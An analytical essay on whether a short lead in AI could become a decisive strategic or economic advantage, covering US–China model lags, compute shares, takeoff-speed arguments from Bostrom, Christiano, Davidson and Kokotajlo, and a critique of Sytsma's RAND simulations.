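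OpenAI's early lead did not stop Anthropic from building a very large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attributes this to coding and other tasks that a model carries out over many steps. The figure comes from the authors' research firm, SemiAnalysis, not from published company accounts. Before June 2026, Anthropic had topped Epoch's index for only about four months in total, while OpenAI had led it for most of the previous three years. 80,000 Hours puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 760 million.

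Anthropic's position may be no safer. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's models do, whereas they say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. If they are right, Chinese developers took about a year and a half to go from impressive benchmark scores to a product that could compete for coding revenue.

### What the rankings leave out

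Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers have begun to hold back some of their strongest. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing suggests that a model can have large effects while ordinary customers have no access to it, though it does not prove that Mythos caused the increase. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should be released.

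ChinaTalk's author adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate, and the right adjustment also depends on how much the leader chooses to release. A leader trying to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to release less, and its lead could then grow without any change in the public rankings.

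If leading developers released less, followers would also have less to copy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk draws on, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation shortens this lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap that roughly matches the lag Epoch observes. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers at all.

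That estimate suggests that about half of the catching up depends on access that the leader could withdraw, but that withdrawing it would add months rather than years to the lead if the relationship between compute and progress stayed the same. Withdrawing access would also be difficult. Anthropic reports early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other defences, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around these defences. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's own computer, the customer can still record each action and train another model on the records.

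Chips and money are much more concentrated than benchmark scores. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. This ratio, roughly five to one, is lower than the Institute for Progress's sixteen to one because it compares countries, not leading laboratories. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan named limited capital as a second constraint on Chinese laboratories. 80,000 Hours puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Anthropic, which favours tighter export controls, calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models.

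Scores stay close despite this because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. A sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings, so on the Institute for Progress's figures each doubling of compute adds only about three months of lead. The advantage is larger in running the models. A country with sixteen times the compute could run sixteen times as many copies of an equally demanding system, and no index of model quality would show the difference.

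An open model can be only a few months behind a closed one and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis index. Both scored about 51, while the best closed model available by then scored 60. The same may be true in cyber. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best models of February 2026, but two months after that, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI says its GLM-5.2 result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

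On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. A seven-month lag comes to about 3.5 points at the slower pace and about eight at the faster one. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If that relationship still holds, a leader eight points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long as its follower can.

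## How accelerating progress could turn a short lead into a decisive one

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability created by a lag of a few months. Bostrom's account of how a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on this relationship. He compares the length of the takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, with the usual lag between the leading project and its nearest competitor.

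If the takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started, since independent projects are rarely that close together. If it lasts for decades, several projects will probably go through it at once. All of them become vastly more capable, but none gets far enough ahead to overpower the rest. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or a few years could go either way. If a follower is six months behind and the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower begins. If the takeoff lasts six years, the same follower is eleven-twelfths of the way through when the leader finishes.

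The lag is the same in both cases, so the argument requires a short takeoff but not an unusually long head start. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be enough, expects a short takeoff because hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At ten times the usual pace, a follower three months behind has two and a half years of ordinary progress to make up. The tenfold figure is a forecast, though, and at twice the usual pace the follower would have only six months of ordinary progress to make up.

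### From a time lead to a capability gap

Suppose that capability doubles every d months, and that the follower moves along the same path as the leader but L months later. At any moment:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

The leader's advantage depends on how many times capability doubles during its lead. If capability doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the leader about 26% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every four months, the same lead makes the leader twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, 16 times as capable.

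The ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. Steady exponential growth, however fast, therefore never enlarges a small relative lead, although the absolute gap keeps growing. The ratio rises only if the time lead lengthens or the doublings come faster.

Doublings do come faster under hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises along with capability. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula gives an infinite value. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. With twelve months left before T, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. A follower with a lag of L months always has L more months to go than the leader, so the ratio between them is:

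(time left + L) / time left = 1 + L / time left

For a three-month lead, this gives:

| Leader's time left before T | Length of the leader's next doubling | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 4 times |
| A quarter of a month | About 4 days | 13 times |

The follower stays three months behind in every row of the table, but the leader's advantage grows from 25% to thirteenfold.

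Capability cannot become infinite, so it must fall below this curve before T. Chips can perform only so many operations a second, and software can presumably become only so efficient. The leader would reach such a limit first. If its growth stopped a quarter of a month before T, it would be 13 times as capable as the follower at that moment. But the follower would keep improving, so the ratio would fall to nine after one month and five after two, and the two would be level after three.

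Acceleration can therefore greatly widen the gap without making it last longer than the original time lead. A leader that wanted permanent dominance would have to use those three months to do something the follower could not later undo. An earlier limit on growth would also make the peak gap smaller. If growth stopped with three months left, the leader would never be more than twice as capable as the follower.

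The formulas also don't determine how much advantage a given ratio gives the leader. An estimated sixteenfold advantage in compute has put the top American laboratories only months ahead of the Chinese ones. A leader with 16 times as many equally good researchers has a different kind of advantage from one whose researchers can invent things that the follower's cannot understand. A capability ratio becomes decisive only if it produces that qualitative advantage, or if greater quantity is enough for the task.

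### The software feedback loop

Whether growth accelerates in this way depends on what drives it. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. Under the paper's general test, progress accelerates if each doubling of its inputs takes less time than the last. Arguments about short leads focus most on the software loop because it needs no new factories.

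A feedback loop starts when AI systems can do the research that improves AI software. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these produce further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of software quality usually takes more work than the last.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two effects using r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done on it doubles. If r is greater than one, progress speeds up even with a fixed stock of chips, and if r is less than one, it slows down.

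Each doubling of the total amount of research takes twice as much work as the previous one, because researchers must do as much new work as everyone before them combined. Suppose r is two. After one doubling of research, software quality has doubled twice, and the same chips can do four times as much research a month. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but at four times the speed it takes half as long. If r is one, the speed only doubles, and the next doubling takes just as long. If r is one half, the speed grows by about 41%, and the next doubling takes about 41% longer.

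If the first doubling of research takes eight months, the consequences for a fixed time lead are as follows:

| Value of r | Time for successive doublings of research | What happens to the leader's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 4, then 2 months | It grows |
| 1 | 8, 8, then 8 months | It stays constant |
| 0.5 | 8, 11, then 16 months | It shrinks |

If r is two, total research follows the 1/(T − t) curve exactly, and software quality follows the square of that curve. A three-month lead therefore makes the leader's software four times as good as the follower's when the leader has three months left before T, which is twice the figure in the earlier table. If r is below one, the software advantage from the same lead shrinks over time, even if the follower never copies anything.

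The calculation assumes that AI does essentially all of the research. If people still had to do part of it, better software would not add workers for that part, and their work would limit the pace of the rest. The calculation also treats r as fixed, although r should fall as software approaches its limits. Finally, it assumes the follower has the same loop and the same number of chips. A leader with more chips would extend its lead in time as well as in capability, while a follower that stole the leader's software could catch up without waiting.

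Researchers have to estimate r from past progress, when people did the work, and the estimates are rough. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which tries to forecast the size of the effect, accepted that crude estimates can be useful but complained that the paper didn't stress enough how crude its own were. The algebra shows what would follow if r were above one, but it is not evidence that r is above one.

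### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Better software alone does not give a country more factories or power stations. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson extends the reasoning to everything a country produces. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

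Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. AGI could change this if it led to the automation of physical work too. A country could then invest its output in more labour, in the form of robots and AI systems, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson illustrates the result with a hyperbolic equation:

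Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the time since the start, and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate equals k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Each country's date T is 1/(kY₀), so the largest country reaches its date first.

In one of Davidson's examples, the leader starts with 50% more output than the follower. At a growth rate of 3% a year, that puts the leader 14 years ahead. If both economies later speed up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

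The example depends on a large initial difference in size, which is why the time lead is so long. If a country's only advantage were a six-month lead in AI, output would have to double in less than a month to produce the same ratio. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade ties countries' growth together, which makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

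Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and if American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stood still, the United States would produce 72% of the total. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far short of half. A bloc would need less growth than a single country, because on Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

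No country makes everything its growth requires. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace those machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had produced more than half the world's output would still do so, and if its output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to bargain for terms that preserved its faster growth.

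He finds it much harder to answer the objection that technology spreads to other countries. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods partly by copying, and trade would carry the leader's new technology abroad. An American company could earn large sums by having its AI systems direct workers in German factories. If several American companies competed for that business, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. German factories would then produce the new robots, which would build the next generation in Germany too.

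Each such sale makes both companies richer, but the rest of the world also learns something from it about how to make the technology. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid sales that its own companies wanted to make, and it would give up income in the short run. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States as it now works would make that effort, partly because excluding other democracies from trade would go against many Americans' values. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips. A small group that had staged a coup might also manage it, with obedient AI systems running the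 government and the economy.

The members of a bloc would worry about being outgrown by each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

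Even a country that succeeded might dominate only temporarily. Once it reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop and others would catch up, as the follower did in the three-month example. Davidson thinks space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, and keep that share after its rivals matched its technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of the resources, because other countries could foresee the result and would have strong reason to stop it.

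A company would find all this harder. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at roughly $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. He later decided that the relevant starting point was the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable. This made the scenario look more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it.

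### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Daniel Kokotajlo made a much stronger claim in a comment on the essay. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Kokotajlo's main reason is that people copy technology at human speed. Engineers need months or years to take a new product apart, work out how it was built, and adapt their own factories. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, copying a product would still take about as long, and the product would be obsolete by the time the engineers finished. He also expects far fewer leaks, because a company whose researchers are AI systems has no human researchers who could change jobs, gossip or spy.

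Davidson replied that other countries would also have powerful AI, either their own or bought from the leader. He saw no reason why AI that makes inventing 100 times faster should speed up copying any less, since the copier does the same kind of work with extra clues. He also thought companies reveal more by selling and publishing than they lose to spies and hackers.

The two then found that Davidson had imagined capable AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo had imagined it on only one, or at least a large gap in quality. The size of that gap depends on how much AI improves during the months that separate the two sides. Kokotajlo used the pace of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that he helped write, in which a project six months behind does research roughly 100 times more slowly than the leader.

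Davidson estimated that at that pace, a six-month lead would mean about a millionfold difference in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. A millionfold difference is about 20 doublings, so effective compute would have to double roughly every nine days. Davidson accepted that a country relying on the follower's AI might then be unable to copy the leader's products in time.

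They still disagreed about what happens afterwards. Davidson expects the software explosion to reach a limit, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry then took many years to expand, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to overlap with the software explosion and to be so fast that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals' AI had caught up. Davidson agreed that a leader in that position could outgrow everyone else, but he doubted that robots and factories could multiply quickly enough to put it there.

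Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much bargaining power other companies would have. Davidson argued that ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months, and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent system could buy the company, hire away its employees, or pay its suppliers to help build competing machines. Davidson thought that even with the suppliers' help, replacing ASML's machines would take many months, using up most or all of the lead.

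Whether a short lead is decisive also depends on compute, as Kokotajlo's own example shows. He first described Israel starting six months ahead of the United States with 5% of the world's compute, less than a tenth of America's share. He then withdrew that version because the United States, with so much more compute, would catch up quickly.

### What continuous progress leaves the runner-up

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) challenges the assumption that the leader will have something its rivals lack. People usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first because it is easier, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent one. Christiano expects the lesser system to bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The leader's best system would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed,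 and the runners-up would have AI nearly as good.

He calls this a slow takeoff, though it is slow only by comparison. His test requires world output to complete a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. When output doubles in a year, a three-month lead amounts to an advantage of about 19%. For the same lead to amount to a 16-fold advantage, output would have to double about every three weeks.

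Christiano's reply is a strong argument against the idea that one laboratory will make a sudden breakthrough and leave everyone else with ordinary technology. It is weaker against acceleration, because the hyperbolic curve has no jumps. A follower can be nearly as capable as the leader a year before T and still end up one-thirteenth as capable, even though progress is continuous throughout. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still too steep to ski. The post also discusses an earlier model of Davidson's, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

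Gradual progress would still help the followers. They would have powerful AI before the leader's became overwhelming, and years of visible change in which to prepare. They could use both to protect themselves or form coalitions. Gradual progress therefore matters for their ability to respond as well as for the size of the gap, but it leaves open whether a very short doubling time could follow those years.

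In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argues that the main disagreement about takeoff speed concerns the period before superintelligence. He thinks weaker systems will already have changed the world radically by the time superintelligence arrives. Believers in a fast takeoff think these systems will be much less useful, so the world could look fairly ordinary until shortly before one project pulls away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued for a fast takeoff, went through the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano in 2021.

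People who expect sudden jumps in AI capability use human evolution as one of their main examples. Humans are far better at technology than chimpanzees, although the difference between their brains seems modest, and a modest improvement in AI might have similarly large effects. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology. AI developers try to make every generation of systems as useful as they can, so they are less likely to overlook a small change that would bring such a large improvement.

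A new algorithm could still produce a jump. Some algorithms need far fewer steps than their predecessors, and their advantage grows with the size of the problem, so a laboratory that found one for a central part of AI research might make a hundredfold gain overnight. When a reader raised this with Christiano, he said he knew of no such case with a significant economic impact, and that even one example would change his view a little. A secret discovery would also weaken his argument about runners-up, because they would be using an inferior method without knowing it.

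### Limits from compute and physical experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. The extra researchers would also need chips to run on. This is an objection to the feedback condition. If experiments are the scarce input, doubling the thinking does not double the research, and the loop may slow even if the AI researchers are excellent.

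If a research project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else instantaneous but cannot shorten the wait, the project runs five times faster. Capability that used to double every year would then double every 2.4 months, and a three-month lead would make the leader about 2.4 times as capable as its rival, compared with 1.19 times before the speed-up. The leader's advantage is still larger than before, but the bottleneck prevents the runaway growth that produced the thirteenfold advantage.

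Better researchers might get round part of this limit by choosing more informative experiments or learning from smaller ones. That would be harder with new weapons, medicines or factories, which have to be physically built and tested. The need for physical work leaves the software loop intact but restricts what the leader can do with the results, so it affects whether a lead in AI becomes power over rivals.

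They could also leave the leader far ahead in software and barely ahead in industry. If factories and robots took a year to double, as Davidson estimates for the period just after AGI, a three-month lead would give the leader about 19% more of them than the follower, however far ahead it was in software. If software then reached its limits, the follower would catch up in software before the leader's factories had doubled once. But if the leader's systems could double its factories every month, the same three months would give it eight times as many.

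## How economic feedback could make a lead permanent

In the examples so far, a follower that is three months behind eventually catches up, because the leader reaches the limits of its technology first. The outcome could differ if the leader spent its income from AI on further advantages faster than the follower could copy them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma works out when that would happen. The paper uses its title term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

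Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this concerns income and does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone. It also depends on which way the gap is moving, so a small lead can qualify if it is widening, while a large one that is shrinking does not. Sytsma does not call such a lead permanent, since outside shocks or policy changes could still reverse it. Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest relies on larger economies growing faster. Sytsma distinguishes the ways a lead might reinforce itself.

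### Three gaps that feed each other

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, X, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, human or AI. The deployment gap, Z, is the difference in how much labour each bloc gains by deploying AI. The hardware gap, H, is the difference in capacity to run AI. Each gap is measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about 100 times as much.

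The gaps change according to three equations:

yearly change in X = φ + λx·X + β·(the smaller of Z and H)

yearly change in Z = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·(the excess of Z over H, if any)

yearly change in H = ψ + μ·Y + λh·H

Here Y is the income gap, which is also a logarithm. The other symbols are fixed numbers, and Sytsma tries many values for each:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
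| λx | How a technology gap shrinks or grows by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

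When λ is negative, imitation and investment by the follower would close the gap if nothing else affected it. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. Only λx can be positive, and a technology lead then compounds, much as it does in the software feedback loop when r is above one. Sytsma treats a positive λx as the sign of an intelligence explosion.

The first equation uses the smaller of Z and H because the leader learns only from AI it runs, and it cannot run more than its hardware allows. Hardware becomes a constraint, or "binds", when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

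If investment responds quickly, the income gap equals X plus Z, or X plus H when hardware is the limiting factor. If investment responds slowly, the income gap is at first only 70% of the productivity gap, because capital accounts for the other 30%. The rest appears as the leader builds up capital. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment can only delay divergence.

### When a lead widens

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of values. In one, called the "stable gap", λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. Suppose the technology gap is 1 and hardware is plentiful. Better technology adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which otherwise shrinks by 15% a year, so the deployment gap levels off at about 2.7. A deployment gap of that size adds 0.53 a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes only 0.15, so the technology gap grows and supports a larger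 deployment gap.

In general, when λx is negative and hardware is plentiful, the lead widens if:

β·ρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the loop from technology to deployment and back, and the right side reflects how fast the two gaps close on their own. For the gap described as stable, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.0225, so that gap is not stable under these conditions.

Now suppose that hardware binds and investment responds quickly. The income gap is then X plus H, and each year 5% of it is added to the hardware gap, which loses 15% of itself. With a technology gap of 1, the hardware gap settles at 0.5. The leader learns enough from running that hardware to add 0.1 a year to its technology lead, which is less than the 0.15 that imitation removes, so its lead shrinks. The condition for widening is now:

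β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

For the stable gap, 0.01 is less than 0.015. The same arithmetic for Sytsma's other illustrations gives:

| Illustration | Hardware plentiful: β·ρ against λx·λz | Hardware binding: β·μ against λx·(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: converges | 0.0005 against 0.06: converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: diverges | 0.01 against 0.015: converges |
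| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: diverges | 0.09 against 0.02: diverges |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01: diverges | 0.015 against 0.005: diverges |

The flywheel scenario shows that a lead can widen without an intelligence explosion. All three of its gaps would shrink by 20% a year if left alone, which is faster than in the stable-gap scenario. But β and ρ are both 0.9, near the top of their ranges, so experience from deployment improves the technology much faster than the follower can imitate it. By the equations, the gaps eventually double about every year when hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years when it is scarce.

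Convergence can also be very slow. Once hardware becomes the limiting factor in the stable gap, the lead takes roughly 30 years to halve, so a follower would still be behind a generation later.

Scarce hardware can also protect the leader, if the leader's extra income buys enough of it. If the technology gap halves every five years, the hardware gap shrinks by 20% a year, and β is 0.5, the lead widens only if μ is above about 0.044. Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP, so this threshold corresponds to a little over 4% of GDP. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of world output in late 2025. If β were 0.2, the threshold would rise to about 8% of GDP. No historical precedent exists for estimating β for AGI, so the amount of spending needed is unknown.

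Sytsma offers this possibility as an answer to people who saw DeepSeek's R1 as proof that AI leads erode. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that efficiency gains can close the gap in models without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. It adds that China's ability to build and deploy at large scale might give it an economic advantage even without the best models. The simulations do not test that case, because they never give the follower a head start in anything.

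### What the simulations found

Because many of the values are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value at random from its range. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The main test was whether the leader's income would be at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. If they started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

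| Head start | Lead converges (fast / slow investment) | Lead diverges but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start gives the diverging runs a larger initial gap, so more of them reach 100-fold in time. It hardly changes how many runs converge.

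Some of the head starts are enormous. At the top of the range, the leader gains 1 natural-log unit a year in technology, deployment and hardware, so after two years it has about seven times the follower's level in each. Its technology and deployment together give it about 55 times the follower's income before any feedback, and less than one more doubling would bring that ratio to 100. Sytsma included such extremes knowing that they might predetermine the outcome.

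Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 96% had a positive λx. In 80 others, the main cause was the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and in only two was it the flywheel alone. Flywheels tend to run into hardware limits as deployment grows, after which the leader's spending on hardware matters more. Runs with an intelligence explosion typically took about ten years to reach 100-fold, although some took only three. The others took a median of about 14.5 years.

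The runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold income ratio ended with an average ratio of only 1.3. With mid-range values and fast investment, a three-month head start produces a lead of nearly that size before any feedback. Many leads that Sytsma counts as self-reinforcing would therefore look unremarkable after 20 years.

The outcomes differ so much because the gaps are measured as logarithms. Each time a gap doubles, the ratio between leader and follower is squared, so a 1.3-fold lead becomes 1.7-fold, then 2.9, 8, 67 and more than 4,000. A run therefore spends a long time with a modest lead and then passes quickly through the large ones. This is also why lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold changes the results by only about one percentage point.

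### How the chosen ranges shape the results

Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws (0.50/0.80) should be positive. Every positive draw leads to divergence by construction. When hardware is plentiful, a positive λx makes λx·λz negative, while β·ρ cannot be negative. Positive draws also lead to divergence when hardware is the binding constraint, because λh + μ is never above zero in the ranges tried.

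The choice of range for λx therefore determined most of the divergence. If the draws were spread evenly, about 2,500 runs had a positive λx, and roughly 78% of them reached a 100-fold gap, while about 1,500 had a negative λx, and roughly 5% of them did. The published 39% to 62% combines these two groups, so it depends on how many values of each sign Sytsma tried and is not a probability that AGI would produce such a gap.

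Nearly all the extreme outcomes in the simulations depend on a self-reinforcing technology lead that grows for 20 years, which is a very strong assumption. The shorter article concludes from the same simulations that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". That is strictly true, as the 82 runs without an intelligence explosion show, but such runs account for few of the extreme outcomes.

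The evidence for the two ends of the range is also unequal. The bottom, −0.30, comes from research on how quickly technical knowledge loses its value, usually put at about 15% a year. The top has no historical precedent, and Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's work on automating AI research. The efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast and that only the leader has it. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation:

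0.5 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.50. The result would be 0.21 if only a tenth of the speed-up remained after imitation, and 1.05 if half did.

For the first fraction, Sytsma cites *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) as evidence that better algorithms account for 40% to 60% of progress at the frontier. The paper's main finding is that developers needed 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012 to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. That figure measures efficiency at one fixed task, so converting it into a share of all AI progress requires further assumptions. Sytsma cites no evidence on how much of a speed-up survives imitation.

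Using the result as λx is also a problem because the calculation gives a constant rate at which the leader pulls away. In the model, λx multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster as its lead grows. The two rates are equal only when the gap, X, is 1, which means that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When X is 4, a λx of 0.50 adds 2 a year to the gap, nearly four times the rate that the calculation supports.

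λx is also unlikely to stay the same for 20 years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that AI software could become a million to ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its effective limits. At four times the recent pace, the leader would use up those gains in about 2.5 to 7 years. Sytsma's intelligence-explosion runs took longer, about ten years on average, to reach 100-fold. His technology gap covers more than AI software, so it might keep growing after software stopped improving, but the estimate behind λx would no longer apply.

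### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested two responses by the follower, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and construction. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to try to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. This weakens the links between technology and deployment but leaves λx unchanged.

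| Response | Intelligence-explosion runs kept below 100-fold | Other runs kept below 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial: medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial: strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment: weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment: medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment: strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works well against a lead built on hardware spending because it interrupts several parts of the loop at once. But in an intelligence explosion, even strong denial delayed the runs that still reached 100-fold by an average of only about 1.3 years.

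This contrast partly reflects how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive draws go up to 0.50, so nearly nine-tenths of those draws would remain positive. A policy that cut λx by 0.30 would do much better, but the model doesn't show whether such a policy is possible. The results for the other runs come from only about 80 cases, and some of their successes may only be delays, because these runs were slower to begin with and a delay of several years could push them past the 20-year cut-off.

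Sytsma also found that acting earlier helps. When the follower applied strong denial early enough, it prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold outcomes in intelligence-explosion runs. According to the shorter article, a policy that works when the leader has twice the follower's income may fail when the leader has five or ten times as much.

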